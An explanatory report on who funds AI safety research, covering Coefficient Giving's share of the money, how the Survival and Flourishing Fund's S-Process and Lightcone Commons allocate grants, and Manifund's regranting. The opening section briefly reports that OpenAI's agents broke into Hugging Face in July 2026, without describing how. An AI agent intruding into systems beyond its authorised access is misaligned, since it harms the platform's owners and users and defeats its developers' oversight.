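# Smaller AI safety funders and the debate over funding concentration

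## Who pays for AI safety research, and how much comes from one funder

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, particularly as they grow more capable. Philanthropists pay for much of it, and most of their money passes through one organisation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Smaller funders provide the rest.

Some AI safety researchers try to train models that do what their developers and users intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities or work on interpretability, which means examining a model's internal workings to learn how it arrives at its outputs. Agent foundations is more mathematical and conceptual. Its researchers study what goals, reasoning and agency are, while most other safety researchers experiment on current models. Each of these is a research agenda, a line of research with its own central questions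 and methods. Totals for "AI safety" giving usually include policy work, training courses and advocacy as well as research.

AI companies employ their own safety researchers, and governments pay for some work. Independent groups have a harder time getting funding because the benefits of their research go to everyone, so few customers have a reason to buy it, and because taking money from a company they are scrutinizing is awkward. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that donors can build up expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Smith had asked about Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving helped to start and to which it gave $36 million in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents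 broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Berger answered that Redwood's kind of work would clearly not exist without philanthropy. He runs the funder and has an interest in saying so, but the example is fair, since OpenAI could call in Redwood only because someone had already funded it.

A philanthropic grant is a gift made for a specific purpose. A donor gives money to a foundation or fund, and its staff or outside evaluators decide who receives it. Researchers can submit an application or respond to a request for proposals, which is a public call for applications on topics the funder has set. Sometimes the funder approaches them, and Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research. A grant normally provides a fixed sum over a fixed period, either for one project or for general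 running costs. The grantee doesn't repay the money or give up any ownership, but it has to secure more funding when the period ends. This is why people worry about a dominant funder, meaning one so large that many recipients could not replace its money if it withdrew.

### How Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, a foundation. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that do the most good per dollar. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, that instead of hiring their own foundation staff, the couple created a separate project with GiveWell, and that other donors could also use the project's research.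 The project began as GiveWell Labs, was renamed Open Philanthropy in 2014 and, according to Coefficient Giving, had become an independent organisation by 2017.

The organisation widened its clientele when it changed its name in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that it would give free advice to anyone planning to donate a significant amount. In the same conversation with Stanford PACS, Tuna said it had directed over $200 million in 2025 for donors other than herself and Moskovitz. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation directed over $1 billion in total that year, across global health, animal welfare, AI and everything else, up more than 50% from the year before. Other donors therefore supplied about a fifth of the total, and Good Ventures still supplies most of the money.

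For a few months in 2022, the field had a second very large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune. The fund collapsed that November when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

### The funders and their shares

The table shows how much eleven funders give to AI safety, in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from public grant lists and announcements, with estimates where those are incomplete. The 2026 figures are forecasts made in mid-2026.

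| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Directs mainly Good Ventures' money; AI safety is one of about a dozen causes | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser that recommends grants to wealthy donors | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Runs grant rounds with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit working on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems | 30 | 100 |
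| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, which mostly supports academics | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps quickly | 10 | no forecast |
| Manifund | Open platform on which chosen individuals recommend grants | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants to individuals and new projects; closed in August 2026 | 3 | no forecast |
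| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund that borrows the Survival and Flourishing Fund's selection method | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that began making grants in 2026 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **554** | **1,780** |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | | **72%** | **56%** |

The largest funder's share is about 72% for 2025 (400 of 554) and 56% for 2026 (1,000 of 1,780). The single grant to Redwood Research was slightly larger than the total the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to 89 recipients' projects in 2025.

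Coefficient Giving's share of funding is forecast to fall from 72% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, mostly because three other funders are expected to give more. Giving by everyone other than Coefficient Giving is forecast to rise about fivefold, from $154 million to $780 million, and $700 million of the 2026 figure comes from Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic. The remaining funders' combined share is forecast to fall from about 12% to about 5%.

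These percentages are approximate. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving covers only the grants it lists publicly under two of its funds. It also makes unpublished grants, and nobody outside the organization knows how much of that money goes to AI safety. If it had given another $100 million to AI safety privately, its share for 2025 would have been 76%.

Some money is also counted twice. For instance, Coefficient Giving has given money to BlueDot, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund has made grants through Manifund. These sums are too small to change the overall picture, as are the two weakest entries in the 2025 column. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has not reported what it spent, so its $10 million is a third of the $30 million it had raised over three years. The Long-Term Future Fund had not published a payout report for a long time. Leaving out both funds would raise the largest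 share to 74%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is firmer because the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #134*, put it at $34 million for the same year.

The 2026 column is much less certain because most of its total depends on a few guesses. Longview's running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the forecast for the year doubles that increase. If Longview moved no more money before December, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants by mid-year and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes, so $250 million is an estimate of the part relevant to AI safety.

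Coefficient Giving's own $1 billion is a forecast too. Smith reported in September that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, so $1 billion for AI safety would be half of its giving, up from about 40% the year before. If the proportion stayed at 40%, it would give $800 million to AI safety, and its share of the field's funding would be 51%. Its share for 2026 can't be estimated much more precisely than somewhere between the low fifties and low sixties, in percent.

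Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who sides with the critics, estimated in October 2026 that Coefficient Giving provided about 71% of the total, which she defines differently. An earlier count of hers shows how much the definitions can vary. According to Fortune (2025), she mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it, and traced more than $1 billion in all to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her work as evidence that somebody had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Because the definitions differ so much, it is partly luck that her 71% is so close to the 72% based on the funders' own announcements, but both figures put Coefficient Giving well above half.

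### Fortunes that rise and fall together

A good part of the eleven funders' money comes from AI companies, particularly Anthropic and OpenAI, so having eleven funders protects less against a bad year than it would if their sources were unrelated.

Tallinn led Anthropic's early $124 million investment round, its Series A, in May 2021, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. To the extent that he has kept his shares, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's budget rises and falls with Anthropic's value. Moskovitz also invested early, but he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is tied almost by definition to OpenAI's. The foundation's 26% stake in the company was worth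 about $130 billion in October 2026, according to Olson (2026) in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

People who work at these companies are another source of funding. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, and the company adds shares of its own when employees donate theirs. Olson reported that about half the staff take part in donation matching.

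Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This overstates the case for money already spent, since most of what Coefficient Giving has directed came from a fortune that Moskovitz made at Facebook, long before Anthropic existed. It better describes the growth in funding that people now expect. A fall in AI share prices would shrink several funders' budgets at once, so a grantee that had spread its risk among them could see them all cut back in the same year.

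Anthropic's share price swung widely in its first weeks on the stock market. Shares sold at $83 in the initial public offering (IPO) closed just above $97 on 19 November, the first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Five days later they were below the offer price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). They fell as low as $73.85 that week but recovered to $106.45 by 30 November (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). On 4 December they reached a record $124.17, then slipped to about $114 the same morning (*Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, from the Chinese business outlet TMTPost).

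The co-founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, about $100 billion at the low, and about $168 billion at the high less than two weeks later.

### The forecast of $40 billion a year

In the September interview with Smith, Berger said that AI wealth could add something like $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He was drawing on a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA Foundation figures reported by Fortune (2026), so the new money would add about 6%.

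Annual giving depends as much on the spending rate as on share prices. US law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, and at that rate the same $370 billion yields $18.5 billion. In *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, Geneva Global expects the new donors to behave much like earlier ones and pay out toward the low end. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* compared the new capital to the budgets of 100 GiveWells and warned that it would arrive faster than anyone could absorb it.

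The forecast covers all causes and doesn't specify a share for AI safety, which will compete with global health, animal welfare and the donors' other interests. Pollard noted that one Anthropic co-founder's first reported gift after the listing was to go to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children. Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, but according to Olson, the company said publicly that its safety and interpretability research would mostly stay in-house and that the fund was for other kinds of giving. Still, even a small share of the forecast giving would matter a great deal to a field of this size, since 5% of $40 billion is $2 billion, more than the table's total for 2026.

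By early December 2026 Anthropic's listing had made the donors rich on paper, but little of the money had moved. Pollard reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. It is also unclear how the money will change the largest funder's share of AI safety funding. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and said that it and the OpenAI Foundation were likely to channel most of the new wealth. Berger expects Coefficient Giving to grow a lot, but said in July that he did not foresee "an overwhelmingly dominant role" for it. Its share will depend on several thousand Anthropic employees, most of whom have not yet decided whether to take advice from Coefficient Giving, from another adviser or from anyone at all.

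## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides Jaan Tallinn's money

Since 2019, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has gathered advice for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, on how to divide his money. It asks several people at once and uses an algorithm to combine their answers.

Tallinn has published his priorities, which include restrictions on AI development. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, described Tallinn's approach as recruiting people he respects who have differing worldviews and giving them a lot of latitude. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that helped build the fund's software. Most of the money goes to work on aligning, controlling or otherwise shaping superintelligent AI. Some has gone to longevity research, a pronatalist group and a campaign to give rivers legal rights.

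### From application to grant

The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", because Tallinn and his advisers can simulate many ways of delegating the money before they settle on one. Advisers called Recommenders evaluate the applications. A round takes six to eight months.

Charities and companies can apply all year through a form, but an independent researcher first needs a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the grant on the researcher's behalf. The same form also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant, a quick grant made before the round ends. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers picks the people who approve these grants, and most recipients have the money within a month of approval. The fund normally deducts the Speculation Grant from the final award.

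Applications also usually need a Speculation Grant to enter the round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications that Recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add an application without one, but rarely do. An applicant therefore almost always needs one early supporter, and Recommenders never consider most applicants without one.

Each Recommender then writes a marginal value function for the applications they evaluate, showing how much good they think each further dollar to an organisation would do. The values usually fall as the grant grows. For example, the first $100,000 might keep a small group open, while the fifth $100,000 might pay for a project it could postpone. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers during the round.

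Tallinn, whom the fund calls the Funder, fills in similar schedules for the Recommenders. He states how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar, and these numbers determine how much money each one controls. The algorithm then has the Recommenders take turns, and at each turn a Recommender's money goes to whatever that person values most among the things nobody has paid for yet. After the money runs out, Tallinn can still adjust the amounts.

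### Why one convinced evaluator can be enough

Suppose Tallinn has $300,000 to give and trusts three Recommenders equally, so each directs one step of $100,000. They assign these values to two organisations, X and Y.

| Recommender | X: first $100,000 | X: second $100,000 | X: third $100,000 | Y: first $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
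| Average | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 3 |

A goes first and pays for X's first step. B values that step at 9, but A has already covered it, so B pays for the second step, which B values at 8. C sees no value in X and gives to Y. X ends up with $200,000 and Y with $100,000.

If Tallinn averaged the three evaluators' values instead, X would get everything, because even its third step (4.7) is higher than Y's first (3). C would have to value Y at more than 14 for Y to get any money. Under turn-taking, any value above zero would be enough, because the algorithm compares C's values only with each other. A single convinced evaluator can therefore get a project funded, as long as Tallinn gives that evaluator enough to spend.

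Turn-taking also tempts Recommenders to understate the value of applicants they expect colleagues to fund, so that they can save money for favourites that nobody else likes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served as a Recommender four times, concedes that people can game the system somewhat. But he thinks the others would notice, and he credits the fund with shutting out those who try.

### The 2025 round

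The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that totals also exceeded the top of the estimate in most of the eleven rounds from 2019 to 2024. The 2024 main round, for example, distributed $19.86 million, while the top of its estimate was $15 million.

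Twelve Recommenders took part, divided into three tracks. The Main Track covered the fund's whole mission. Recommenders on the Freedom Track looked for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or elsewhere, and those on the Fairness Track looked for ways to use AI to empower people who have little say. Applicants could flag an application for either specialised track, but every Recommender could put money into any eligible application.

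| Source of the recommendation | Recommenders | Estimate ($ millions) | Recommended ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Freedom Track | 3 | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | 2–4 | 1.80 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | simulated | none given | 3.58 |

A grant's track is a poor guide to its subject. Applications flagged only for freedom received $1.11 million, a small fraction of what the Freedom Track's three members directed. Those three directed about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for a Main Track member and $0.6 million for a Fairness Track member. The Freedom and Fairness Tracks started with the same planned budget, so Tallinn's weights and final adjustments probably account for much of the gap between them. Tallinn decides how widely the S-Process spreads judgement across its twelve participants.

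The award to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looks like a real case of the worked example. MIRI is one of the oldest AI safety groups and now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It received $46,000 from the Main Track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track, which made it the third-largest recipient of the round. A panel that had to agree might well have given it much less.

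The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. The fund publishes amounts by track, not by person, so one to three people could account for the $1,561,000. The amounts also show only who paid for a grant, and a recommender can approve of one without paying. In the example, B valued X's first step highly but paid nothing for it. Two of the six Main Track Recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were MIRI's president and chief executive. If they sat out the decision on their own employer, only four Main Track Recommenders could have supported it.

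The full list of nearly ninety grants is better evidence. Thirty of them came entirely from one track (17 from Freedom, 10 from Main and 3 from Fairness). These averaged about $150,000, while the rest averaged about $510,000. Projects that appealed to only one group of evaluators often got funded, but their grants were usually small, with MIRI's an exception.

The fund also uses something close to the averaging rule from the example. Its Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated participant that averages everyone's marginal value functions, giving each person equal influence. It directed $3.58 million of its own, about 40% of which went to three groups: FAR AI, which does technical safety research; the Centre for the Governance of AI; and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The Main Track had given FAR AI only $63,000 and the Centre for the Governance of AI nothing. So the simulated Recommender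 helps organisations that many people like moderately, which can receive too little under turn-taking. Almost two thirds of the grants, including MIRI's, contained no money from it, although in some cases other Recommenders may have provided the funding first.

Not all of the $34.33 million was for AI safety. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to keep dangerous sequences from people who might misuse them, received $1.5 million, the fourth-largest award. Most tallies include the whole round as AI safety funding, which somewhat overstates the amount that went to the field.

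### Matching pledges

In 2025 the fund also began to offer matching pledges, which are promises to match what a recipient raises from other donors at a fixed ratio. It wanted the pledges to diversify funding, encourage other donors and make recipients more independent. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who agreed to take some or all of their money this way, and took account of the outside donations they would have to attract. Pledges made up $9.7 million of the round, or 28%.

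The matching ratio determines how much a recipient must raise from others to collect its full pledge. MIRI's award included a pledge of $1,392,000. At one to one, MIRI would have to raise the same amount. It would need only $464,000 if Tallinn gave three dollars for each outside dollar, but almost $2.8 million if he gave fifty cents.

Whether pledges diversify funding depends on what the other donors would have done without them. One recipient of a pledge, commenting under Habryka's post, wrote that "lots of the matching isn't really counterfactual", meaning that much of the outside money would have come anyway. That seems likely for established groups with loyal donors. A pledge does more for a group that has never had to look beyond one or two funders, but it is also riskier, because such a group could lose part of its award if it fails to raise the outside money. If that money came from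 Coefficient Giving, the pledge would not reduce the field's dependence on its largest funder.

### The 2026 round

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. The main round, with the same three tracks, would distribute $14 million to $28 million. Three new theme rounds would distribute $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare, and "human self-enhancement and empowerment", which covers technologies people could use to improve their own bodies and minds. Each theme round has its own Recommenders. The fund scheduled recommendations for September 2026 in the main round and for the end of November in the theme rounds, with the last payments due by the end of March 2027.

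The organisers presented the theme rounds as a way to reach organisations that the S-Process had not historically supported. Applicants to the climate round needed no connection to AI. Up to $12 million of the headline figure was for other causes, so it is a poorer guide to AI safety spending than in earlier years. The mid-2026 forecast of $30 million is the midpoint of the range for all causes, so the AI safety part will probably be smaller unless the fund overshoots its estimate again.

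### Too many applications, and one donor

Mowshowitz wrote that the 2026 round had over 200 applications even after the Speculation Grant filter, while the fund asks Recommenders for a nominal 30 hours. That leaves at most nine minutes per application, even for someone who attends no meetings and writes no notes. He usually spends more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as much, and already knew many of the applicants, but he still felt short of time. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down", partly because it required everyone to go through all the applications more than once.

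Habryka made a similar complaint, and a commenter who helps run the S-Process replied that Recommenders have to skim every application but don't have to evaluate them all. Mowshowitz thought that new AI tools had helped in 2026 and that further gains would be easy. He also accepted the specific criticisms in a separate post by a writer he called Zack, but he still viewed the process positively overall. He is an insider, one of the three people who directed $14 million through the Freedom Track in 2025, so his complaints deserve more weight than his endorsement.

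Overload probably matters more here than it would in a committee, because turn-taking relies on the chance that a single evaluator may see something the others miss. With nine minutes per application, evaluators are more likely to fall back on groups they already know. Some of the evaluators also stay the same. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Mowshowitz and Nell Watson on the Freedom Track, and both returned to it the next year.

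The other objection is that the process depends entirely on Tallinn. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he was the largest of several donors in the second half of 2023, but the 2024 and 2025 announcements name only him. His investment in Anthropic could also give him a financial reason to be lenient with AI companies.

The grants show little sign of that. In 2025 Tallinn's money went to MIRI, whose preferred policy would stop Anthropic's main business, and to AI Lab Watch, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. The more serious risk is that one person can cut the budget for any reason, and having twelve Recommenders does not protect recipients from that.

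### Lightcone Commons

In 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that opens the method to many donors. As in the S-Process, evaluators rank their preferred grants, and donors decide how much money to route through each evaluator. Donors can also pick projects directly or bring their own evaluators. Habryka invited anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join. Donors can look through the applications and simulate the results before they commit.

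When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose a donor with $3 million wants the project to receive up to $100,000 in total, and a donor with $1 million wants it to receive up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger donor pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller donor then pays the last $50,000 alone. The rule responds to a familiar problem in philanthropy, where each donor would prefer to give last, after others have paid for the projects everybody likes.

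No donor or evaluator can block another's grant. Habryka also dropped parts of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, including the tracks, the compulsory meetings, the boost for matching pledges and the need for a Speculation Grant. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, which is how Mowshowitz plans to cope with the volume. For urgent cases, donors can give chosen individuals a budget for immediate grants. If evaluators later allocate money to the same project, the money first repays that budget.

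Donors pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000. This pays for more careful work than a nominal 30 hours allows, but it also rewards evaluators for persuading donors, which is a different skill from picking good grants.

Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. His tentative list included $10 million from Tallinn, if others matched it, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. The list also included at least $5 million in total from two anonymous donors, and about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Recipients would have a new place to apply, but on those figures around 60% of the money would come from Tallinn and Moskovitz, whose fortunes already paid for much of the field.

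Of the seven evaluators Habryka had confirmed for the first round, Mowshowitz and Soares had been Recommenders in 2025, and Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky both came from MIRI. Habryka selects the evaluators himself, except for those donors bring in, and his staff give every application star ratings before the evaluators read it. A commenter asked how much those ratings would influence funding decisions. They could matter a lot to evaluators who don't read most of the applications.

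Lightcone Commons has since decided its first-round grants. According to its *Apply for funding*, donors and evaluators each choose whether to publish what they funded or recommended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes nearly all of its recommendations, so outsiders can check how the S-Process behaves. If many donors on the new platform keep their grants private, outsiders won't be able to check its grants in the same way.

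Smaller funds have begun to use the platform too. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, planned to use it for very small grants from a fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Others are wary of granting so much money on individual judgement. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, sensed a return to the freewheeling grantmaking of 2022, when the FTX Future Fund gave chosen individuals budgets to hand out, and asked what Lightcone Commons could do to make it go better this time. Habryka's rules partly address this concern. Evaluators must do basic fraud checks, and donors can require a review before any immediate grant goes out, though they can also choose to have no review.

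## How the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and Schmidt Sciences choose grants

For nine years, anyone with an idea for reducing AI risk could ask the Long-Term Future Fund for a small grant, without needing an introduction or an organisation behind them. When the fund closed in August 2026, its managers chose to spend most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. Manifund gives chosen individuals a budget to spend on their own judgement. Schmidt Sciences sets research questions and pays mostly academics to answer them.

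### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund was part of EA Funds. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to EA Funds, the fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totalling just under $35 million. The average grant was therefore about $42,000, enough to pay a researcher for several months.

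The fund raised money from individual donors and larger funders. Most of its managers ran organisations, did research or worked on AI policy, and made grants part-time. The theory was that they would judge projects better than full-time grantmakers because they did the same kind of work as the applicants.

For several years the fund also had close ties to Coefficient Giving. Asya Bergal became the fund's chair in February 2021 and took a job at Coefficient Giving two months later. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and met regularly with Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds. Coefficient Giving supplied a substantial part of the fund's budget and paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, which were about $700,000 in 2022.

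After the FTX Future Fund collapsed, EA Funds and Coefficient Giving both wanted EA Funds to be visibly independent. In 2023, EA Funds announced that Bergal would step down as chair and that Parikh would meet with a different board member. Coefficient Giving replaced its fixed grant with a six-month offer to add two dollars to every dollar the public gave, up to $3.5 million. It would not match very large donors, because Zabel did not want the fund to depend on them instead.

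Parikh thought the fund could find $1 million a month of projects worth supporting. He expected the public to give $120,000 a month, which the match would turn into $360,000, leaving $640,000 a month of good projects unfunded. Donors gave more than he expected, using up the whole match by 21 December 2023, which means they gave about $1.75 million in roughly four months. Even so, the fund still relied on Coefficient Giving, which supplied two of every three dollars raised this way, although public donations now determined how much it paid.

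Parikh said the fund was closing in 2026 partly because several other funders now had large programmes for the same kinds of applicants, whereas few others had made AI safety grants when it started. He and the other managers also thought they had better uses for their time. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons.

Small grants involve a lot of routine work, which suits full-time grantmakers better than part-time ones, but Parikh doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop a deep understanding of the field.

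Parikh was often most excited by the unusual grants, but they took up a disproportionate amount of time. Grants to individuals, companies or groups close to politics could create legal problems for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund, or damage its reputation. Parikh found that he was considering only grants the charity could handle. He thought its caution was reasonable, but it discouraged the kind of grants that applicants would struggle to get elsewhere.

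The managers kept control of up to three quarters of the remaining money and planned to spend it mainly in Lightcone Commons' first round. The rest, about $1 million, went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, as a seed grant. This suggests the old fund had around $4 million left.

The successor has a new name because Parikh thought the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, who were leaving. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full-time. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the fund accepts applications at any time and usually gives $10,000 to $150,000. It funds work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI. Lundin's team wants to help people start organisations because the field already has many courses and fellowships but too few places for their graduates to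 work.

A full-time team should be able to answer applicants faster, although it may know less about current research than the practitioners it replaces. Money is the more immediate limit, since $1 million pays for about a dozen grants of $80,000, the middle of the usual range. The old fund gave away about $10 million in 2022 alone. EA Funds promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked people to judge the new fund by its reports, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lets people donate to the new fund but doesn't recommend it, because the group hasn't evaluated it yet.

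### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund still prefers part-time grantmakers. Every year since 2023 it has raised money from donors and divided it among people who already work in AI safety, an arrangement called regranting. These regrantors don't need a committee's approval. In 2025 Manifund offered them budgets of $100,000 or more and said it could get money to a recipient in less than a week. It asks donors to contribute an extra 5% toward its running costs.

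The 2025 regrantors included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Manifund looks for regrantors with good judgement, at least five hours a month to spare and contacts that other funders lack. It mostly avoids professional grantmakers. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few opportunities that others have missed.

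Thirteen regrantors at Manifund gave away about $2 million in 2025, though that total probably covers fifteen months. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants under that year's budget, made between April 2025 and June 2026. Half of the grants were for $6,000 or less, and some paid for a student to present a poster at a conference. Two regrantors put $100,000 into a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI.

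Eight projects received over half of the money, so it was more concentrated than the number of grants suggests. Forethought, which studies how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. These grants don't seem to fit Manifund's advice to favour small grants to people whom other funders don't know about, since five regrantors are unlikely to have discovered Forethought separately. Four regrantors gave Lightcone Infrastructure a total of $135,000. At least two of them had a good reason, since they wrote that Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual sources.

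Regrantors find projects through people they know, which creates conflicts of interest. In May 2025, three regrantors gave $5,000 each to the team behind the AI 2027 forecast, whose members included another regrantor, Thomas Larsen. Manifund publishes the grants and usually the regrantor's reasons, so outsiders can spot such connections, but a regrantor who decides alone has no colleagues to object before the money goes out.

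### What was the grant to Timaeus worth?

Manifund's main evidence that regranting works is a grant to Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops inside AI models during training. Four regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving gave it $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million.

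Manifund (2026) calculated what its $143,000 grant to Timaeus would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divided that by the $599,700 Timaeus had raised in 2023. This gives a 53-fold return, which would make Manifund's grant worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had budgeted for all its regranting to date.

The 20% of the credit assigned to Timaeus is a guess, which Manifund called conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The other half came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Manifund acknowledged that one founder, Geoffrey Irving, might deserve much of the credit. Timaeus would need at least 14% of the credit for this one grant to cover the whole regranting budget.

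The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a startup raises money, it issues new shares, so earlier investors own a smaller part of the company. Manifund assumed that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year. If that fraction was 20%, which is fairly normal for a startup, the funding rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have reduced the early donors' stake to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of its original size.

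| Timaeus's share of the credit | Value of Manifund's $143,000 | Value after dilution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |

After dilution, Manifund's own estimate of 20% no longer covers the $5.2 million.

Manifund also picked this case in hindsight, from 331 grants to 201 projects. The case still has some value as evidence, because regranting is a bet that a few large successes will make up for many failures. But one success can't show whether the regrantors had good judgement or were lucky. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used a completely different method and backed Timaeus a few months later. By the same arithmetic, its $455,000 would be worth $24 million before dilution.

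My largest doubt would remain even if every number were right, because the calculation counts a grant as an achievement.

Coefficient Giving decided to spend $160 million on Resolution, which has had only a few months to produce anything with the money. If regrants are judged by how much their recipients get from the largest funder, a project that did excellent work but never won that funder over would score close to zero, even though regrantors are supposed to find projects that funder misses.

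One reader of Manifund's post suggested that when a large funder backs a project, it should repay any small funder that had already supported it, much as Lightcone Commons repays donors' budgets for immediate grants. Small funders could then grant the same money again, but they would do best by predicting which projects Coefficient Giving would like.

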